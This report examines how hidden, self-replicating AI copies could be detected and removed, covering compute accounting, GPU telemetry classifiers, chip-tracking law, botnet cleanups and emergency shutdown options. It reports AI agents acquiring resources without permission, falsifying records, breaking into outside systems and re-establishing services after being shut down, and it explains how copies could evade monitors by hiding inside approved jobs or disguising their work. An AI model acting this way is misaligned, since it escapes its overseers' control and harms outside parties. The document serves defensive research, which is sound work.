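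Alerts on new long-running jobs would be a more direct way to detect running copies. An agent's work normally ends when its task does, while a copy meant to last has to keep a program running or arrange for one to restart. A defender can ask for an explanation whenever a job has no named owner, starts without approval or runs well past its expected end. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's tester at Anthropic found cloud jobs that monitoring didn't cover, so this check is not yet routine everywhere.

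Published detection rates for job alerts are hard to find, but the base rates are much more favourable than for single actions. If a company starts 10,000 long-running jobs a day and the alert wrongly flags 1% of them, a small team could check the resulting 100 cases a day. The alert would miss a copy running inside an approved job. Finding that copy would require checking whether the job's hardware use matches its stated purpose.

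## Accounting for computing hardware and its use

Compute accounting starts from the hardware, rather than from the programs a company knows about, as job alerts do. It adds up all the AI computing that took place and checks whether known jobs explain it. A running copy has to use somebody's processors, so in principle a hidden one adds computing that known jobs don't explain. Ideally, declared jobs would explain 100% of the total, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how countries could check one another's AI development. If they explain a high enough share, that rules out large-scale undeclared computing on the clusters counted. Hidden copies could still be missed, because they may need only a few chips and may run on hardware that nobody is counting.

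### Inside a company

A company that owns its chips can look for mismatches among its inventory, power readings, bills, and the log of its scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines). A server that draws full power while the scheduler lists it as idle is running something that nobody scheduled. A cloud bill that the job records don't explain suggests that a person or an agent has rented machines outside the normal process. The comparison works best if no single account can alter all the records, because an agent that helps run the scheduler might also be able to edit its log.

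Comparing totals is easy, but it misses small copies. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can measure their total use to within 0.5%. A gap of fewer than about 500 chips could then be measurement error. A copy running on one eight-chip server accounts for 0.008% of the total, so sixty such copies could run at once without exceeding that error.

Adding more meters helps only if their errors are independent. If each reading across 100,000 chips were off by a random 0.5%, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would typically be off by less than two chips' worth (0.5% × √100,000 ≈ 1.6). But every meter of one type may read slightly low, or the job records may leave out the same overhead everywhere, and errors like these don't cancel.

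For a company that relies on power readings, 0.5% is probably optimistic, because the same amount of energy can pay for very different amounts of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on NVIDIA A100 GPUs and found that the costliest kind of operation used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. An inspector who knows only the energy total and the declared work has to allow for hidden work of up to

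(uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

provided that the chip also has time to do it. Even if the inspector can confirm which number format the declared work used, this upper limit comes to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because chips process some number formats faster than others. In an actual demonstration, the researchers fitted in hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

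The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, can rerun the declared work, and can make fairly strong assumptions about the hidden work and the machine's idle power. The calculation assumes the operator is trying to fool an outsider. A company checking its own machines is better placed, since it can read the clock speeds and repeat a job whenever it likes. Still, 5.9% of 100,000 chips would be 5,900, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't yet extended the calculation to a whole facility.

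The company can detect an eight-chip copy only if it checks each job. The 100,000 chips make up 12,500 eight-chip servers, and the company can try to match each server to a known job. The copy would then account for all of one server's activity rather than a tiny share of the total. If the check wrongly flagged 0.1% of servers a day, staff would have 12 or 13 cases to investigate daily. METR thought agents could plausibly start small deployments in early 2026, and a company that compares only totals would be looking for larger ones.

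A copy inside an approved job is harder to find. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to compare the hours chips were active with the hours the declared work would have needed if it ran efficiently. But real jobs often run inefficiently for innocent reasons. Overheating GPUs and congested network links can cut throughput by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A copy that took eight chips from a 64-chip job would slow it by about an eighth, which an engineer could easily blame on a bad network link. A slowdown that lasts for weeks would be more suspicious, so it helps to compare each job with its own history.

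This is the most promising level of accounting against hidden copies, because the company already has the records and the authority to stop any job it can't explain. The main uncertainty is how thoroughly companies do this accounting. Their public reports have much more about monitoring what agents write than about reconciling GPU hours.

### At cloud providers

A cloud provider knows which customer rented each GPU and for how long, but it normally doesn't look at what the customer runs. It can check who the customer is and infer something about the work from what it can observe outside the customer's software.

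Some providers already check the identity of new customers, one of the obstacles that models struggled with in RepliBench. These checks help against an agent that tries to open its own account, but do much less against one that uses an existing customer's account, because the provider checked the customer and not whoever is using the account now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists validating customer information among its "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and need continual adaptation rather than a technical fix.

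A provider also sees only its own customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a single actor may be coordinating many apparently separate cloud customers. A population of copies could likewise appear to be many small customers, each with one or two GPUs.

Most research on inferring what a GPU is doing focuses on training, because proposed AI rules mostly cover large training runs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They recorded about 117 GPU-hours of work on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. At a provider with 50,000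 GPUs doing something other than training, that would be about 1,500 false alarms at any one time.

The researchers also disguised training using 20 families of methods over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of the training hidden by the hardest new disguises, which were designed with knowledge of how it worked. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it detected all the training disguised that way.

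These readings come from software on the machine. That is acceptable when a provider monitors a customer who controls only part of that software, but less so when an intruder or rogue agent has taken over the whole machine and can falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. From five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Disguising training made it 28% to 69% slower. However, the probe requires physical access to the hardware, and they tested only one GPU.

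A hidden copy runs inference, as many honest customers do, so the 98.2% and 97% figures are much less relevant to hidden copies than they look. The probe could catch a copy on a machine whose user claims to be rendering video, but it couldn't distinguish a copy from a customer's chatbot. An earlier system called WAVE can tell different kinds of inference apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. However, according to Rahman and Tajdari, the tool it relies on adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. No provider could make its customers' jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

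Another approach detects any departure from the declared work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or performing inference, then set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds. It also produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 100,000 GPUs each produced one every 8.8 hours, staff would receive about 270,000 a day.

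This approach could be adapted to hidden copies by comparing each machine's activity with its schedule. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings and included only one kind of inference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Idling and inference evidently look very different, so this comparison ought to detect a model running on a machine that is scheduled to be idle. A copy running among ordinary inference jobs, however, would probably look like one of them.

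The reference recordings must also be free of undeclared work. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of it in the recordings could stop the alarm from working without any sign that something was wrong. If a copy were already running when a company recorded its normal activity, the alarm might treat the copy as normal. The company should therefore make the recordings on freshly wiped machines and regularly test the alarm with work that it ought to flag, although such tests exposed only some of the failures.

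The risk to privacy depends on how detailed the readings are. Readings taken once a second don't include a customer's data, code or model weights. A fast probe is more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks, so a provider's stored recordings could become a target for theft. But the probe's accuracy barely fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a provider could probably collect much less data and still get most of the benefit.

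### Across countries

Governments have the least detailed view, and their first problem is finding the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons. States would track inventories, monitor shipments, report suspicious ones to allies, and use firmware, the basic software built into a chip, to check where each chip is. They would also verify that obsolete chips go out of service. This matters for hidden copies because nobody is accounting for a chip that has left the inventory but still works.

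One way to verify a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. This can show that a chip isn't on another continent, but not which building it is in.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the government a year after enactment to require it for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that on-site audits are only one of about four options the Commerce Department could choose from. She also objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move hardware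 before inspectors arrive. The objection is fair and applies even more strongly to a hidden copy, because stopping a program is much quicker than moving a server.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirement. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites and could indicate which country a chip is in.

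The Chip Security Act was not law as of 5 December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text has a good chance of becoming law.

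Even so, the law would do little about hidden copies. Its purpose is to stop chips from reaching China and other restricted destinations, and a copy could run on a chip in a permitted location. The requirement also wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. As Rahman and Tajdari argue, a regulator needs to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are.

The proposals that deal with use are more demanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have countries accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off, and people or approved devices would check that they did. The draft cites as precedents the round-the-clock surveillance used by nuclear inspectors and the rule that American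 slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. Switching off the chips would stop any copy running on them, but it wouldn't affect stored copies or copies at undeclared clusters.

Inspectors might also monitor a data centre's power use from outside. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of whole data centres, a detector that follows this rhythm found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The harmless activity in those simulations was mostly inference, which has no steady rhythm. The method therefore classes inference as harmless, although it is the sort of work a hidden copy does.

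Rules based on the amount of computing would also miss a small running copy. A US executive order that was in force until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations to produce a token, so a copy producing 50 tokens a second would take over a million years to reach that total. Such rules were never meant to find small running copies, and a government that wanted to find them would have to write different ones.

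### What exists now

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Use against a running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Job records, power readings and bills inside companies | In use, though how carefully companies compare them is unclear | Good, if the company checks each job |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | In use at some providers | Hinders new accounts, but not the misuse of existing ones |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Announced in December 2025 for customers who want it | Helps an owner keep track of its own chips |
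| Classifying work from built-in GPU readings | Prototype, tested on nine types of GPU | Finds training; can't tell a copy's inference from a customer's |
| Current probes on GPU power cables | Prototype, tested on one GPU at a time | Could show activity on a machine that should be idle |
| Detecting training from a data centre's power | Tested only in simulation | Little, unless the copy is training a model |
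| Compulsory location checks on exported chips | Bill before Congress | Little, except for smuggled chips |
| International registries and continuous inspection | Proposed | Potentially good at declared sites |

The measures in use are mostly ordinary business records that companies keep for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. Nearly all the research on new instruments concerns training rather than the use of trained models. Researchers could fill much of this gap fairly cheaply by repeating the existing experiments with an unauthorised model running on machines that are meant to be idle or doing other work.

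### Laptops and household devices

All of this accounting covers chips in data centres, but small open-weight models can run elsewhere. The compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B fits on one gaming card, and Anthropic's researchers ran a model on a group of cheap TV boxes. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for governing AI generally leave out consumer hardware. Even a complete account of the world's data-centre chips would therefore not reveal a copy running on somebody's gaming computer.

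Including such machines would require somebody to collect continuous readings from people's own computers, and the owners, or any malware on the machines, could tamper with the readings. It would also be a lot of surveillance for a system that looks for training and would miss a copy performing inference. These are bigger obstacles than technical accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari tested three consumer GPUs, including one in a laptop, and their classifier correctly identified ordinary work every time on all three, even when it had been trained only on other types of GPU.

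Defenders of compute accounting can reply that copies on consumer devices are slower and weaker. The difference in speed comes mostly from memory. An ordinary model has to read all its weights to produce each token, so its maximum speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. For a 17.5 GB model, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Hardware | Data read from memory per second | Maximum speed | Time to write 100,000 tokens |
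|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with fairly fast memory | 100 GB | About 6 tokens a second | About 5 hours |
| H200 data-centre GPU | 4,800 GB | About 270 tokens a second | About 6 minutes |

Real speeds are lower, and a data-centre GPU has the further advantage of handling many conversations at once. Size is an even firmer limit, because a trillion-parameter model that needs 16 data-centre GPUs won't run at a useful speed on anything in an ordinary home. The largest models are therefore mostly confined to hardware that companies and governments could account for. If more capable copies are more dangerous, hardware accounting covers the most dangerous ones best.

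This is a good reply to the fear that a frontier model could hide on computers in people's homes. It is less convincing about whether a copy could survive there, because a copy doesn't have to run fast to survive. A program that takes five hours to finish a task can still renew a password or restart another copy. The computer's owner might notice the fan noise or the electricity bill, since a gaming computer that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day. A TV box uses far less power and attracts less attention.

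Weaker models are also becoming more capable. In the Palisade tests, the same Qwen model produced working copies more often than Claude Opus 4, a leading model when it came out a year earlier, although Opus had to install a larger model. Abilities that once required a data centre have been reaching single gaming cards within about a year. Each time this happens, a rule that covers only data-centre chips protects less.

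Compute accounting also misses agents made of text files, but for a different reason. Their inference runs in a provider's data centre, where every GPU-hour has an owner, a purpose and a paying customer, so the provider's records show no unaccounted-for use.

For now, a company that checks each job on its own servers could be fairly confident that no trillion-parameter copy was running on them. It would have weaker grounds for ruling out a small copy inside an approved job, and no grounds for ruling one out on the laptops its staff take home.

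## Removing copies once one has been found

A defender who finds one hidden copy has to consider that there may be others, and a single copy left behind could restart the rest. Suppose there are 100 copies and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance of finding each copy is 95%, the chance of finding them all falls to about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the search would need about a 99.95% chance of finding each one.

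A second search helps a great deal if it works differently from the first. If two independent searches each miss 1% of copies, the chance that both miss a given copy is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of finding all of 100 copies rises to 99%. Running the same scan twice helps much less because it will mostly miss the same copies.

In practice, nobody knows how many copies there are, but two different searches can give an estimate. Suppose one finds 80 copies and the other finds 75, with 60 on both lists. The second search found three quarters of the copies on the first list, so it probably found about three quarters of all copies, which would make the total about 100. The two lists contain 95 different copies, so about five would still be missing. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both searches to find, such as those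 on forgotten machines.

The 37% figure is too pessimistic if the copies share something that defenders can learn from the first copy and search for elsewhere, such as identical files, an account or connections to the same server. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all 100 copies contact one server whose records list every copy. If defenders use the 99% search otherwise, their overall chance of finding all the copies is about 94%. But a stored copy makes no connections, and agents that rewrite their own files gradually lose the features they shared.

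### The record with worms and botnets

The best measurements of a long clean-up come from Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a patch, but a third of machines still lacked it the following January. A group of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, a technique called sinkholing. This cut most of the machines off from the worm's makers, who later abandoned them.

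Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to track the remaining infections. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. The number fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in the slowest and by more than 50% in the fastest. At 37% a year, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to send internet providers lists of infected machines and help customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. This is a fairly weak test of such centres, since only a handful of countries had one and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened. Some providers may also have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer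 seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that notified customers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it infected, so its victims were apparently slower than most people to replace their computers.

Police worked much faster against Emotet, a criminal botnet that installed other malware for paying customers. They had gained access to its servers, and in January 2021 they replaced the malware on them with their own file. Infected computers then downloaded this file as a routine update. Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The police file cut these computers off from Emotet's operators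 but did not remove any other malware that Emotet had installed.

Three months later, German police used the same route to uninstall Emotet itself, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that roughly a million computers received the command. Yet Emotet was operating again almost ten months after the January takedown, a comeback that The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* called surprising.

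Another botnet, TrickBot, helped bring Emotet back. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point saw it spreading new samples of Emotet. TrickBot had survived an operation in October 2020 that took down 94% of its core servers, and it had more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. Clearing Emotet from a million computers did not stop somebody who still had the software, and another way to distribute it, from starting again. A hidden AI could likewise be restarted from a copy stored on one overlooked disk.

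PlugX, a spying tool used by hackers whom the US government links to China, shows that a worm can keep running after its makers abandon it. One version spread through USB drives and contacted a single IP address. According to SecurityWeek, its makers probably abandoned the address because the worm had infected more machines than they could manage. Sekoia, a French security company, took over the address in September 2023 for $7. In *Unplugging PlugX*, two of the company's researchers, Aimé and Meslay (2024), reported that more than 2.5 million different IP addresses contacted it over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day. The daily figure is probably a better guide to the number of infected machines, because many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses.

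Sekoia could command the malware to delete itself, but doing this on strangers' computers raised legal problems, so it left the decision to national authorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 showed interest in active removal and ten went ahead. French police and the Paris prosecutor supervised the campaign, which sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 IP addresses.

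In the United States, the FBI first tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else on a computer. It then obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI did not warn the owners beforehand because the hackers might have used the time to change the malware, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

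According to the FBI, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023 (Schneier (2025), in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*). That total therefore amounts to about one cleaned computer or network for every eleven addresses, though this probably understates the FBI's success because a computer's address can change. The campaign also relied mainly on a simple command that cleaned the computer but not the USB drives. An infected drive in a drawer is much like a stored AI copy, since no command can reach it until someone plugs it in.

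| Malware | Machines affected | Machines cleaned | Time and legal basis | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions | No central removal; infections fell 37% a year in the median country | Six years of records; mostly voluntary action by owners and providers | Nearly a million infected machines |
| Emotet | About 1.6 million | Roughly 1 million received the uninstall command | Three months from takedown to removal; police powers in several countries | Other malware it had installed, and the means to relaunch it |
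| PlugX worm | 90,000–100,000 IP addresses a day | About 4,258 US computers and networks; commands sent to 5,539 addresses in the wider campaign | About five months in the US, under nine warrants; judicial supervision in France | Infected USB drives, and machines in countries that took no action |

### Whether a surviving AI copy would be as harmless

Most of the machines that still had Conficker in 2014 did little harm because the worm received no instructions. Abandoned malware can still become dangerous if someone else takes control of it. Aimé and Meslay point out that anyone who acquired the PlugX address could have sent commands to every machine that contacted it. A leftover infection is also a sign that a computer is poorly protected. Over six weeks, about 15% of the IP addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious criminal botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap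 was 6% when the lists were compared day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

Some AI copies, such as agents made of text files and the worm in Anthropic's test network, would be just as dependent on a distant machine. But a copy with its own weights and enough hardware to run them already has its instructions and can work out what to do next without waiting for anyone. The fact that lingering old worms have been mostly harmless is therefore little reassurance about this kind of copy, though it is still a fair guide to stored copies that have nothing left to start them.

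An independent copy would also be harder to remove. Police were able to clear Emotet and PlugX from thousands of machines at once because both accepted commands or updates from a central server. An AI copy might have no such server, and a capable agent might not obey an order to delete itself. Defenders would then have to rely on each machine's owner. A cloud company can shut down a rented server in minutes, but home users would probably be as slow to clean their computers as they were with Conficker.

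If defenders can reach all the copies they know of, they should generally remove them at the same time. Removing copies one at a time gives the remaining ones a chance to move. The FBI's reason for not warning the owners of infected computers applies more strongly to agents that can notice a removal and react.

### Emergency options with worldwide reach

Vermeer (2025) considers what governments could do if dangerous copies had spread too widely for the methods above to work. His paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes an AI that is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and most of the options would be too drastic for dealing with a few suspicious servers.

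The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can predict how much computing equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, and people would need it to respond to any copies that survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

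The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, as well as physically disconnecting networks. No single point controls the internet, and the companies that run its main routes are spread across many countries. There are also more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and a great deal of private cabling. He thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful. A partial one could still slow the copies down, but it would disrupt banking, emergency services and much else. It would not remove any copies, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

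The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the copies. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the copies need. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies and delete them. Only this option, of the three, is designed to find and remove each copy, and Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the copies would have to use whatever hardware they could find.

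A tool restricted enough to be safe may be too weak to remove the copies. A less restricted one would be another self-spreading AI on other people's computers, and defenders might end up with two populations to remove. The legal obstacles would also be large, since only ten countries went ahead with deleting PlugX, even though that used a much simpler command.

Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate plans before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His case for planning ahead seems right even for much smaller incidents. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better when defenders know where the copies are.

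### Separating containment from removal

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a broader plan that includes those local measures. It separates containment, which stops an AI from spreading or acting freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the danger permanently. If authorities restore networks and computers before neutralising the threat, they return to roughly where they were before containment. OpenAI had a small-scale version of this problem in July 2026, when new agents set up another message board as soon as the company had rebuilt the service.

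At the growth rate in the earlier illustration, a single copy that restarted after the restrictions ended would become 100 in about 20 days.

For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers. These are automatic cut-offs set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should disconnect the AI by default, and the affected machines should restart in a restricted "safe mode". For an AI that actively resists control, he proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Both types of response have three classes of severity.

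| Measure | Reach | Main side effects | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0: isolating systems, automatic cut-offs | Up to a single data centre | Lost work and interrupted services | Usually the company that runs the systems |
| Class 1: shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network | Regional, national or wider | Serious economic damage and broken supply chains | National authorities, with other countries' help if copies cross borders |
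| Class 2: shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Very large areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people | The highest political level |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Potentially global, with many explosions | Widespread loss of power and a risk of nuclear war | A US decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Global in theory, partial in practice | Disruption of finance, public safety and communications | Cooperation from, or control over, network operators in many countries |
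| Specialised AI tools | Any machine they can enter | A risk of losing control of the tools | Unsettled; probably permission in each country |

The distinction between accidental and deliberate incidents is useful for planning but may be hard to apply during an incident. When agents took over the German wiki, the first person to notice saw what looked like spam. The automatic measures in class 0 are the most practical part of the plan because they do relatively little damage if the alarm is false. Companies can install them now and don't have to know whether an agent is hostile before cutting it off.

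For hidden copies, the plan's biggest gap is verification. Gruetzemacher wants the strongest restrictions to last until people have verified that the AI is gone, but he leaves the methods of detection and verification to later work. Someone who had found 99 of 100 copies would see a quiet network and might well declare success. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a dormant AI would create strong pressure to lift the restrictions. His surest solution is to replace the affected equipment, which is reasonable for one laboratory but hardly possible for the world's computers.

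When to lift restrictions therefore depends partly on how expensive and disruptive they are. A company can keep a suspect server disconnected for a year at little expense. It could not keep a whole cloud region off for that long, and no government could go that long without its power grid. So small measures have an advantage over large ones against lasting copies, because defenders can leave them in place while they search.

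### Warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, proposes a scale for deciding how worried to be before an emergency. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats and looks for seven signs in AI systems: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

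Level 0 is normal operation, with five warning levels above it. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in everyday use, or several studies that find the same sign. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of incidents across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people have fundamentally lost control, corrective measures don't work and the harm is large.

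The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on the scale. The agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they also acquired resources without permission, falsified some records and harmed an outside company, which sounds more like level 4. The scale also handles hidden copies poorly. A single self-sustaining copy on an outside server would count as an isolated incident, probably level 2, even though it should prompt an urgent search for others.

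No level automatically triggers a specific action, such as a shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology wants organisations to agree on their responses before a threshold is crossed, and has left concrete measures to later publications. A simpler trigger would probably work better for hidden copies. One confirmed unauthorised copy outside the developer's systems could be enough to require saving the logs, revoking the credentials the copy used and alerting other likely hosts.

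### What governments and companies have practised

Governments have experience removing ordinary malware. TechTarget describes court-approved deletions as common practice for the FBI and the US Justice Department, and ten countries used a shared system in the PlugX campaign. Courts could also approve the deletion of AI copies on American computers, provided that defenders had a way to remove them remotely.

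Exercises about rogue AI have mostly concerned high-level decisions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior national security advisers responding to a worldwide cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The exercise showed a major need to identify who or what was behind the attack. This proved realistic when OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The Institute for Security and Technology also ran two tabletop exercises, which revealed large gaps in what participants knew about the consequences of losing control of an AI.

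Firm commitments to respond are scarcer. A bipartisan US bill from September 2025 included loss of control among the incidents the Energy Department might have to evaluate, but evaluating a danger does not ensure that anyone is ready to remove it. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute stopped misbehaving agents on their own machines in 2026, but neither case tested whether anyone could find and remove copies spread across other people's machines.

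A company could test part of this cheaply by having one team place harmless dummy copies around its own network and another team search for them. The test would need many dummies to be informative. If the searchers found all of 20 dummies, their true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. To be 95% confident that the searchers find at least 99% of copies, the company would need them to find about 300 dummies without missing any. Even with a 99% success rate, they would have only a 37% chance of finding all of 100 real copies.
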